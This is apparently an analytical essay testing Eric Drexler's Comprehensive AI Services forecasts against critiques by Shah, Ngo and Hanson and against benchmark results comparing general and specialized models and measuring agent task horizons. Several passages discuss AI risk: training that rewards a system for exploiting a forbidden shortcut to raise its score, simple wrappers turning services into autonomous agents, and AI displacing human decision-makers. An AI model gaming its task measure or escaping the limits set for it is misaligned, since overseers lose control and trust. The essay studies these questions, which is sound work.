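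### Services first, and little reason to build AGI agents

Drexler's services-first claim, made in section I.9, is that high-level AI services will arrive before general agents. He called it "a robust conclusion" in the afterword. He argues in section 11 that a system able to rewrite itself into a superintelligence would first have to be good at developing AI. Developers would have less capable versions before they had such a system, and would naturally use them for ordinary research and products. By the time anyone could build an AGI agent, the world would already be full of very capable services.

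Drexler made his weak-incentive claim in Section 12, where he wrote that there is "no compelling, practical motivation" for building self-modifying AGI agents, because a pool of services that can make new services would already provide whatever customers want. He accepted that scientific curiosity would push people toward such agents, but he thought that military and economic competition, which he considered stronger forces, did not require them.

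The argument is partly true by definition, because a comprehensive set of services can do anything useful that an AGI agent can do. Whether it can do so as well and as cheaply is an open question, and Drexler relied mainly on the argument from specialization to answer it. The claim is also about self-modifying agents. An agent that books flights or writes software for a customer does not count against it, because Drexler expected people to want AI that plans and acts. The clearest counterexample would be a company that competes by letting a general agent rewrite itself in pursuit of open-ended goals.

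Drexler did not fear the services themselves because he thought systems optimized for limited tasks would not pursue anything outside them. In section 11.6, he argued that pushing a system to perform better tightens the limits on its behavior, though many people had assumed it would loosen them. Effective optimization cuts the resources a system spends on anything except its task, so the optimized parts of an AI development system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the report on the forum LessWrong in January 2019, compared this to vehicles. Engineers optimize a racing car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, and neither becomes a generally capable vehicle.

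One reader objected in the comments under Shah's summary that breaking out of a task's limits is easy because designers cannot list all the holes in those limits. Shah answered that a system gets good only at what it has practiced, and that training would discourage breaking out because the first clumsy attempt would not help with the task. This answer works for behavior that is useless for the task, but training would reward a forbidden shortcut that improves the score on the first try. The bounded-task claim is therefore most secure where the developers' measure of success matches what they want.

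Drexler made several smaller forecasts that events can also contradict.

| Forecast | Section | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will consist of distinct components, such as one for vision and one for planning | 15.4 | Leading systems do both jobs in one undivided network |
| Developers will improve agents mainly by central training on the pooled experience of many copies | 16 | Leading agents learn mostly as individuals |
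| Machine learning can produce broad models of what people approve of | 22 | Developers try and the models are of little use |
| Leaders will hand fast tactical decisions to AI but keep the strategic ones | 27 | Leaders routinely give up strategic decisions as well |
| Neural networks will use ordinary software, such as programs for physics and symbolic mathematics | 37.8.3 | Networks cannot operate such software reliably |

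Drexler stated the approval forecast more firmly in the talk than in section 22. In that section he wrote mostly about what such models "could" do. He listed possible training material, including news, fiction, advice columns, court records and sitcoms, and suggested a public contest in which people would try to fool the AI with difficult cases. In the talk he said that high-level AI was very unlikely to arrive without this kind of resource.

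### Where Drexler hedged

Section 4 of the report is titled "The AI-services model includes both descriptive and prescriptive aspects". Drexler believed that AI was already developing as services and that this path was safer, so developers should deliberately stay on it. If they left it, his advice might still be good, but his forecast would have failed, because he also argued that the path was natural and involved no loss of speed or efficiency.

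The forecast in section 3.6 is harder to score because Drexler expected that services such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design "will or readily could" run on substantially distinct systems. In a heading in section 29, he likewise wrote that services "will (or readily could)" precede superintelligent agents. "Readily could" is a claim about feasibility, so he would not be proved wrong if nobody built such systems. The fair approach is to score the "will" and note that he was less than certain of it.

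In section 12.10, Drexler wrote that because so many people want to realize the dream of AGI, it will probably happen "unless actively prevented", and that advanced services would make it easier. This is consistent with his weak-incentive claim only because he separated practical motives from the dream. The existence of AGI agents would therefore not be enough to refute him. A grader would also need to know why people built them.

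Drexler also warned, in Section 14, that AI services could do harm. They could help people build dangerous agents, give criminals and other bad actors more power, disrupt employment and privacy, and supply products that are pleasing but addictive and harmful. Services could also interact so that together they act as an unintended agent. Drexler thought it possible, or even likely, that people would build adaptive agents with open-ended goals such as making money, and he considered these an especially difficult problem. In 2023, he wrote in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* that he had meant to add to the concerns about agents, not dismiss them.

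### One trained system or many parts

Shah accepted that services would come first, but didn't expect them to stay ahead. He concluded from recent AI research that end-to-end training works better than a structured approach. In end-to-end training, developers train one system to turn raw input into the final output, without designing the stages in between. This method had already overtaken structured approaches in computer vision and language processing, and robotics seemed to be next. Structured systems tend to be available sooner because they need less computing power. But Shah expected a single general agent, once somebody could build one, to outperform the collection of services at most tasks.

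In an emailed reply, which Shah quoted with permission, Drexler called the belief that AGI agents would be more integrated, flexible or efficient an "illusion of simplicity". He thought people who imagine such an agent put all the difficult machinery in a closed box and forget that somebody has to build it. This is a fair warning about how hard the agent would be to design, but it has less force if training can produce the machinery without anyone designing it.

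After the exchange, Shah separated two questions. The first was whether systems would be modular and transparent or opaque and well integrated, and Shah and Drexler disagreed about this. Shah expected modular systems to come first for any particular task and integrated ones to replace them gradually as computing power, data and model capacity grew. The second was whether integrated systems would pursue long-term goals of their own. Shah thought it reasonable to predict that they would specialize in particular bounded tasks instead. The success of end-to-end training is therefore not enough to show that general models succeeded, since a world with one integrated network for translation and another for driving would match Shah's prediction about structure and Drexler's about scope.

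The AI researcher Richard Ngo most directly challenged the specialization claim by disputing Drexler's expectation that different tasks would share little. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) observes that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do, and Ngo expected the tasks done by AI to share a lot too. If many services turn out to need similar faculties, merging them into one system will be more efficient. A system that can pick up new tasks quickly, as people do, will also be more efficient because nobody will have to retrain it each time.

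Ngo also doubted that people could divide difficult tasks in the way Drexler's model requires. Writing the critique, for example, required Ngo to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it along the way and draw on wide background knowledge. Ngo found it hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Ngo accepted that an advanced AI might have modules, but thought training would find better ones than people could specify. If any useful piece of computation counted as a service, Ngo added, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the word would no longer indicate how a system was built.

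Like Shah, Ngo agreed with part of the forecast, and was sympathetic to the idea that services would be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single system could do nearly everything. For example, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do. But Ngo thought the first strongly superhuman general system would most likely be an open-ended agent, and noted that many researchers expected to build one by training agents in simulated worlds. The critics could therefore be right about merging even if they were wrong about the training method.

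In the discussion of Shah's summary, the commenter jvmncs proposed an arrangement between the two extremes. Several products, such as text classifiers, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translator, would all use one language-modelling service. Each would send information about its errors back to the service, improving it for all of them. This shared service resembles a base model. Shah broadly agreed that the arrangement was possible.

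In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), the blogger Peter McCluskey suggested a way to measure modularity and made one of the few numerical predictions in the debate. He reasoned that the driving software of a self-driving car would contain more than ten independently trained machine-learning modules if Drexler was right, and fewer than ten if he was wrong. A brief search did not reveal the actual number. The threshold is arbitrary, and a car is a narrow system however many modules it has, so the test bears on Drexler's forecast about components but hardly at all on general models.

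### How services could turn into agents

Tallinn had told Karnofsky in 2011 that a trivial program could turn a tool into an agent. Wei Dai raised much the same problem for Drexler in the LessWrong discussion. Someone could connect a service that makes plans to a service that carries them out, and give both internet access. Dai asked why this would be hard, and saw no reason to expect a long interval between powerful services and powerful agents. Drexler had relied on such an interval in section 32, where he argued that the world could use advanced services to prepare its defenses before dangerous agents appeared.

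Shah answered that Drexler would not call the assembled system an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system toward one long-term goal and its behavior would depend on what its user asked the planner for. This may be a correct reading of Drexler, but it makes the weak-incentive claim harder to test. If a planner connected to the internet doesn't count as an AGI agent however capable it becomes, very few of the systems that companies might want to build would contradict him.

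Ngo thought that the pressure for efficiency would remove people from decision-making. Once a chief executive could no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, the company would have no reason to keep the executive. The separate services would then merge into one system that made the decisions, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. But he thought it less likely than Ngo did, because people in charge would want to keep their authority and strategic decisions seldom have to be made as fast as tactical ones. Shareholders may be able to overrule those executives, though, if replacing them benefits the company.

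Drexler wanted people, with help from AI, to split a project such as curing cancer into narrower tasks that they could check, rather than give an AI the whole project and leave it to work alone. McCluskey guessed that this human control would delay a cure by anywhere from hours to months, and that most people would accept the delay. He could not think of a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use an AGI agent, but found the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling".

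McCluskey also said that if developers had to give their systems broad goals to compete, it would be a sign that CAIS was failing. This is a better test than the number of modules in a car, because Drexler's forecast depends on developers' incentives. McCluskey was about 50 percent confident that CAIS, together with ordinary vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI. That was an estimate about safety, not about whether AI would remain specialized.

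### Hanson on size and structure

Hanson compared the dispute to one about the size of firms. He and Drexler had both argued against "lumpiness", Hanson in innovations and Drexler in tasks. Hanson understood the critics to mean that efficiency would create large natural lumps, or services so broad that splitting them up would be wasteful. Marx and Engels had similarly expected that under capitalism a monopolist would take over each industry, and that the monopolists would then merge into a few giants. Hanson wrote that most scholars today do not think firms would become so large, even without regulation.

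Economists explain the size of firms partly by when a company should make something itself rather than buy it. Making it tends to be better if the work needs close coordination with the company's main decisions, or if a useful contract with a supplier is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson suspected that the critics were repeating the old mistakes of overestimating how easy it is to build huge firms and large, unstructured software systems.

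Drexler accepted that recent machine-learning systems had less visible structure than the programs they replaced. But he thought it a "vast exaggeration" to infer that much larger systems would have little structure. He wrote that even the best systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure, and that systems with much greater scope would need a lot more.

Ngo had already allowed for internal structure, so this part of Hanson's answer does not address the main objection. The comparison with firms is more useful because it shows what must be true for Drexler to be right. Separate suppliers do well when each can do its job without knowing much of what the others know. If translation, programming and legal work all draw on the same knowledge, and that knowledge is expensive to acquire, a developer that has paid for it has a strong reason to offer all three.

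## Experiments comparing general models with specialized ones

Experiments can test whether translation, programming and legal work draw on the same knowledge. Drexler expected a single system to show diminishing returns as it covered more of human knowledge. If he was right, a model trained for one field should keep outperforming general models in that field, however large they become.

GPT-3 gave the first strong hint that the forecast of narrow, specialized services might be wrong. In 2020, the usual way to do well at a language task was to train a model further on thousands of examples of that task, which produced a separate model for each one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, tested the model without this step. GPT-3 received a description of each task in words, often with a few worked examples, and continued the text. Its 175 billion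 parameters stayed the same throughout. On some tests it came close to the best specialized models, and on others it struggled. Specialized models still had most of the top scores.

### Finance

*BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters that Bloomberg, the financial data company, built to test whether training on good financial text gives better results on financial tasks. It was a serious attempt at a specialized model, since GPT-3 had taken only 1.8 times as much computing power to train. BloombergGPT beat the earlier general models that Bloomberg compared it with.

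GPT-4 came out in the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* They ran GPT-4 on public tests that Bloomberg had used, gave it the same number of worked examples as Bloomberg had given its own model, and took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper. They also included small models trained for a single task. The scores below are out of 100.

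| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is positive or negative | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging the tone of news and posts toward a particular subject | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding the names of people, places and organizations in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions about company accounts | 76 | 43 | 61 |

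GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, and by 33 points on the one that needed the most reasoning. BloombergGPT won only at finding names. Financial training can't explain that win, because GPT-NeoX, a general model less than half BloombergGPT's size, also scored 61 on that task.

The small models did much better against GPT-4. One led by nine points on headlines, and another led by nine points on identifying how two companies or people in a filing are related, a task that is not in the table. The best method for finding names was an older statistical one trained on similar agreements. Its score fell from 83 to 17 when researchers trained it on general text instead. It was excellent at one narrow job and nearly useless at closely related ones, much like the narrow services Drexler described.

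Li and colleagues did not control for model size and suspected that GPT-4 did better partly because it was larger, so the comparison is a poor test of what financial data adds. It is still relevant to Drexler's forecast because he expected diminishing returns from a system meant to cover everything, and GPT-4 beat its predecessor on nearly all the financial tests without special training in finance.

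BloombergGPT outperformed the general models of its day but did not hold that lead against GPT-4. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) still credits it with proving that domain-specific models are more effective for financial tasks.

### Medicine

The results in medicine were closer. Google made Med-PaLM 2 by training a general model further on medical questions. It scored 86.5 percent on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4 percent when given the same five worked examples before every question.

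Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, then raised GPT-4's score to 90.2 percent without further training. Their method, Medprompt, has GPT-4 write an explanation for each question in a bank of practice questions, and discards any explanation that leads to a wrong answer. For each new question, Medprompt finds the five most similar practice questions and gives them to GPT-4 with their explanations. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the answer options shuffled each time, and Medprompt takes the most common answer.

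Nothing in this procedure is specific to medicine. It raised GPT-4's scores by 7.1 points on the medical tests and by 7.3 points on a group of other tests that included law, accounting and philosophy. GPT-4 also scored higher when given its own explanations (86.9 percent) than when given the ones clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2 (83.8 percent).

Nori and colleagues kept a fifth of the questions hidden until the end to check that they hadn't fitted the method to the test, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the rest. But the two systems had different base models, and GPT-4 had some specialist help because the practice questions were medical. The result shows that a strong general model with a cheap, general method could beat a specialist, but not that medical training is useless.

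A better way to measure the value of medical training is to compare a medical model with the general model it was made from. *Medmarks* (2026) does this with several recent models and finds that medical training helped on most of the tests. But the gain can be short-lived. The medical model Baichuan-M2 beat its own base model, but a newer general model, Qwen3 30B, narrowly overtook it on one part of the test suite (a win rate of 0.559 against 0.552) while trailing it on another (0.413 against 0.476).

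Medical models do much worse than the best general models. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 percent, well ahead of every medical model. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical version of its small open model Gemma, scored 5.9 percent. That was close to the 6.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general Google model, so medical training can be useful to someone who needs a small model.

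Much of what medical training adds may be facts that a general model could look up. *MedMeta* (2026) compares the conclusions that MedGemma and Gemma wrote for reviews that combine many medical studies. AI judges preferred MedGemma's conclusions when both models worked from memory. When both models received source material, neither human experts nor AI judges found a significant difference.

Specialized training can also make a model worse at general tasks. In *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), a model's average score on general tests fell from 54.1 to 40.7 after medical training, though mixing in some general material brought it back to 49.9. A specialized model can even do worse than a general one in its own subject. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a medical model with 8 billion parameters that understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart.

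Some researchers no longer test specialized medical models. *MedTextWeaver* (2026) leaves them out on the grounds that general models have consistently done better. Its example compares GPT-4 with two medical models of only 7 billion parameters each, which is as much a comparison of size as of training. Researchers who stop testing specialized models won't notice if those models catch up.

Some evidence suggests that specialized tools are still competitive in actual clinical work. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts compared answers to questions that had come up in patient care, and OpenEvidence, a tool made for doctors, ranked first on every criterion. Unlike exam questions, questions from a clinic often have no single correct answer, so a system could be best at one kind and not the other. Researchers are still arguing about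 this. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a study that, according to its title, found that general models outperform clinical tools on benchmarks, and a reply that the benchmarks were too limited. The experts who ranked OpenEvidence first were also judging a finished product, so its lead could come from a specially trained model, which would support Drexler, or from whatever the company built around a general one, which would not.

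### Programming and mathematics contests

OpenAI could make a cleaner comparison in programming because it had built both the general model and the specialized one. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1, a general model trained to reason at length before it answers. To make a specialized version, called o1-ioi, OpenAI trained a copy of o1 further on programming and added a strategy that its engineers had designed for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students.

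Each IOI problem is divided into subtasks that earn points separately, and a contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The engineers had o1-ioi write 10,000 programs for each subtask. Their strategy then grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted programs from the highest-ranked ones.

On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o1 had a rating of 1673, and o1-ioi, the specialized version, reached 2214. OpenAI then tested o3, a newer general model that had received more reinforcement learning but had no hand-built contest strategy, and it reached 2724. On the IOI 2024 problems, with 50 submissions each, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 and o3 scored 396, which was enough for a gold medal. During training, o3 had learned on its own to write a slow but simple program and use it to check the answers of a faster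 one.

Both systems were tested on the same problems with the same submission limit, but o3 had more training and more recent data. As in medicine, the specialized model beat its base model but lost to a later general model.

Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. The systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini read the problems in ordinary English, finished within the students' time limit and scored 35, a gold-medal result. An experimental general model from OpenAI also scored 35. DeepMind had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to learn from, so it was not purely general,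 but it needed no formal language and no separate system for geometry.

Specialized methods then returned in programming. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a hand-built procedure for grouping and ranking programs, much like o1-ioi's, to bring the general model gpt-oss-120b to gold level at IOI 2025. A year later, some of the same NVIDIA researchers trained models specifically for contests and reported the strongest result for a specialist in any of these fields (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). Their larger model attempted the IOI 2026 problems during the contest, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27.

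Their smaller model may be more relevant to Drexler's forecast, because narrow training made up for a very large difference in size. The model uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. Training for contests raised its score on single attempts at IOI 2025 from 22 to 49 percent of the available points, compared with 46 percent for a general NVIDIA model that uses 55 billion parameters at a time.

But both specialized models were trained on solutions written by general models. The smaller one was trained on 1.2 million step-by-step solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the IOI 2026 system on solutions from GLM-5.2. On single attempts at IOI 2025, the version trained on GLM-5.2's solutions scored 59 percent, while GLM-5.2 itself scored 66 percent. The smaller model did score higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a different programming test, by 71.6 to 69.5 percent. Ficek and colleagues give no IOI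 2026 score for GLM-5.2 with the same search procedure, so it isn't clear how much of the record score came from specialized training and how much from generating and testing a huge number of programs.

### Translation

Drexler gave translation as an example of a service that would, or readily could, run on a system of its own. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds an annual contest in which professional annotators mark the errors in each system's output.

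General models won the WMT machine translation task in both 2024 and 2025. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in 9 of 11 language pairs, and the translation model Unbabel-Tower70B, the best system entered by a participant, was among them in 8 (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

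Automatic scoring would have given the opposite result. It ranked Unbabel-Tower70B first in every language pair in 2024, and another specialist, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in all but one in 2025. The human annotators disagreed both times. The organizers suspected that Unbabel's system did so well because it chose among its draft translations using the same metric as the automatic ranking. Comparisons that rely on automatic scores may therefore overrate specialized systems tuned to those scores.

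By 2026, even entrants to the contest were building on general-purpose methods. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) had language models write and revise several versions of each passage, then vote between pairs of them. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the 2026 systems automatically and consistently placed strong general systems such as GPT-5.5 near the top.

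The strongest evidence for specialized models comes from *Hy-MT3* (2026), which describes a translation model made by the Chinese company Tencent. The model covers 102 languages and uses 3 billion parameters at a time. Tencent compared it with leading general models and older commercial translators. In the table, "thinking" means that a model reasons at length before it answers, which usually improves the translation but takes several times as much computing.

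| System | WMT26 test, first score | WMT26 test, second score | Difficult texts that need expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3 (specialist) | 85.6 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, without thinking | 86.9 | 81.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with thinking | 89.5 | 81.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with thinking | 89.2 | 81.3 | 92.9 |
| Microsoft Translator (specialist) | 66.5 | 67.0 | 71.1 |

AI models did the scoring, and different judges produced the two WMT26 columns. Hy-MT3 is a few points behind the best general models in the first column and practically level with them in the second. One of the judges for the first column was a DeepSeek model that also competed and, in its thinking mode, got the highest mark. The gap between Hy-MT3 and the leaders is small enough to depend on the choice of judge. Microsoft Translator is far behind on every measure.

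Hy-MT3 also needs less than a thirtieth of the computing power of Qwen3.8-Max, which it slightly beats on Tencent's overall average. It came first in a comparison on translating text for video games, where terms have to stay consistent and a damaged formatting tag can break the program. Human evaluators gave it 89.6 points, compared with 88.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it made terminology errors in 0.08 percent of samples, compared with Gemini's 0.54 percent. The comparison did not include GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

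The specialized model's weakness is in difficult texts that need expert knowledge. Tencent's explanation is that larger models can store more knowledge about the world. Drexler's broadly knowledgeable translation system would have to learn much of what a general model learns, and a developer who had paid to train it would have little reason to use it only for translation.

### Why generality paid

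In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett used invented prices to explain the economics of general and specialized models. In his example, training a system from scratch for one task, such as translation or driving, costs $1 trillion. A developer can instead spend $999 billion once on a general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task. For one task, both methods cost $1 trillion. For two tasks, separate systems cost $2 trillion, while the adapted general model costs $1.001 trillion. For 100 tasks, the totals are $100 trillion and $1.099 trillion.

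More generally, if the general model costs G, adapting it to one task costs a, and building one system from scratch costs s, the general model is cheaper when the number of tasks is greater than G/(s − a). With Barnett's prices, this threshold is exactly one task. If the general model cost $50 trillion, about fifty times as much, it would still be cheaper for 51 or more tasks.

The argument requires adaptation to take little work, though the prices don't matter much. The experiments suggest that it does. Adapting GPT-4 took a few worked examples for the financial tests and a bank of practice questions for the medical ones. Drexler's analogy with a company's departments implied that adaptation would be harder, because chemistry and finance have little in common. Ficek and colleagues also found that a strong model adapted a little can do better than a weak one adapted a lot. They trained their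 larger model once on about 478,000 solutions. They trained their smaller one three times on 1.2 million solutions and then used reinforcement learning on it, but the larger model still did better on all three of their programming tests.

Barnett's example also helps explain why Drexler's forecast looked reasonable when he made it. In 2018 most training runs were cheap, so developers wasted little money by training a new model for each task. This became expensive only when good models cost a lot to train.

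### What would favor specialists

The example leaves out the cost of running a model. A large general model uses more computing power on each request, partly because it contains a lot of knowledge that the request doesn't need. If a specialized model costs $10 million to make and saves one cent per request, it pays for itself after a billion requests. A popular translation service could reach that number quickly, but a program that helps lawyers draft patent appeals probably never would. Specialized models should therefore do best at tasks that are common, stable and fairly easy to define.

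Developers now tend to promote specialized models as a way to save money or resources. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes Cohere's translation model as "cost-effective" in its subtitle. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) recommends small German medical models as a way to save resources, and aims to narrow the gap with much larger general models rather than beat them.

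Baichuan-M2 and o1-ioi both beat the models they were built from, but newer general models then overtook them. If general models improved more slowly, a specialized model would keep its lead longer, and its developer would have more time to earn back the cost. The comparisons since 2020 come from a period of very fast progress, so they may make specialization look like a worse investment than it would be if progress were slower.

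### The verdict on specialization

The experiments can show only where ability comes from, but that is enough to test the specialization claim, which was that broad ability would come from combining many narrower systems. Test scores don't show which models people buy. A hospital may prefer a slightly weaker model that it can run on its own computers, and a company may pay for the best general model to do work that a cheap specialized model could do equally well.

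Many of the successful specialized models could count as evidence for either side. Med-PaLM 2, MedGemma and o1-ioi each did a limited job, as Drexler expected, but each began as a general model. All three support Drexler if we count products, but they support his critics if we ask how the products got their abilities. The second test is more relevant because the claim is about abilities.

The specialization claim failed. Single models trained on a broad mixture of text could eventually answer medical questions, analyze company accounts, write programs and translate, and they overtook models built for those fields on most of the tests. Developers do combine models into teams of agents, but those agents are usually general models themselves. Ngo had expected different tasks to rely on much the same abilities, so these results would have surprised someone who agreed with Ngo in 2019 much less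 than someone who agreed with Drexler.

Drexler was right that specialization is useful. It still improves most models at the task they are specialized for, and it can make them far cheaper to run. Some specialization also survives inside single models. Hy-MT3 and NVIDIA's contest models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, a design related to the network of small "experts" that Drexler described in 2019. But he claimed that broad ability would come from specialization, whereas developers have mostly added specialization afterward.

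Drexler did not expect one architecture to be optimal for Go, face recognition and translation alike. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3 and its successors, for translation in 2017, and others have since used it to recognize images and play chess. One design has therefore spread much further than his forecast might suggest. But "optimal" is a high standard, and none of these experiments compares architectures on all three tasks, so the forecast is still unresolved.

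## What deployed systems do: tools, services and agents

People can use the same general model in very different ways, which test scores don't show. A lawyer can ask it a question and decide what to do with the answer, or a company can have it work on the company's software for hours without supervision. Karnofsky expected people to go on using advanced AI mainly for answers, and Drexler expected bounded services to arrive before general agents.

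### Services came before agents

Companies turned general models into products in roughly the order that Drexler's services-first claim implied.

| Date | Product | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | OpenAI's programming interface for GPT-3 | Continues a piece of text that a customer's software sends it |
| June 2022 | GitHub Copilot, on general sale | Suggests lines of code, which a programmer accepts or rejects |
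| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Answers questions and drafts text |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's "computer use" preview | Clicks and types on a computer |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator preview | Fills in forms and places orders on websites |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Code preview | Edits files and runs programs |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's Codex | Writes, runs and corrects software |

The products from before late 2024 returned text and left a person to decide what to do with it, while the later ones take actions. These later products began as experiments or programming aids and then reached other office workers. Hale (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* that Anthropic's agent for general office work became available in web browsers and on phones in July 2026.

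Enthusiasts had tried to build agents much earlier. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer published Auto-GPT, a free program that repeatedly prompted the model for the next step toward a goal and then carried it out. It closely resembled the trivial "master" program that Tallinn had described to Karnofsky in 2011. Auto-GPT attracted a huge following but often got stuck repeating the same steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later estimated that GPT-4 could complete only about half of the software tasks that take a person four or five minutes. People already wanted agents, but agents came second because the models weren't good enough yet.

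Services came first, as Drexler predicted, partly because developers had less capable systems first and put them to ordinary use, as he had expected. This is only weak evidence for his view over rival ones, because Shah and Ngo had both agreed that services would come first, and Yudkowsky's forecast was compatible with that.

The interval also gave the world less opportunity than Drexler had hoped to use advanced services to prepare defenses against dangerous agents. Large AI companies released their first agents only about two years after ChatGPT, and they used the same models for chat and for agents. Anthropic's first computer-using agent, for example, ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company also offered for chat.

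The order, services before agents, also holds on a stricter reading, in which Drexler meant services far more capable than those of 2022 and agents that rewrite themselves. Services have since become much more capable, and no company sells a general agent that rewrites itself.

### How much agents can do

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives each task to an agent six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's "50 percent time horizon" is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent runs.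 Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That is about 32 times as long, or five doublings in twenty months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks because METR's older set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

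The growth would mean less if longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The progress since March 2025 began above 30 minutes, so the easy range can't explain it.

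Agents have also improved at paid work outside software. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, still less than half of the projects, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

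Everyday work is harder for agents than METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR also bases its horizons on the work of a new hire or freelancer rather than someone who already knows the project. Even on METR's tasks, success is uneven. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

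The gap grows when the work depends on judgment. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own staff could use, and the staff found none of them good enough, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

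*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real task that an agent can complete 80 percent of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference may arise because employees can ask for things that nobody could do, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. Even so, Naam's figures are a better guide than the 27 hours for a manager deciding what to hand over to an agent.

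### Who does the acting

Karnofsky claimed that people would by default use AI as a tool, having it display its options and then acting for themselves. He never said that agents would be impossible to build, so how people use the systems they have is better evidence about his claim than whether agents can be built.

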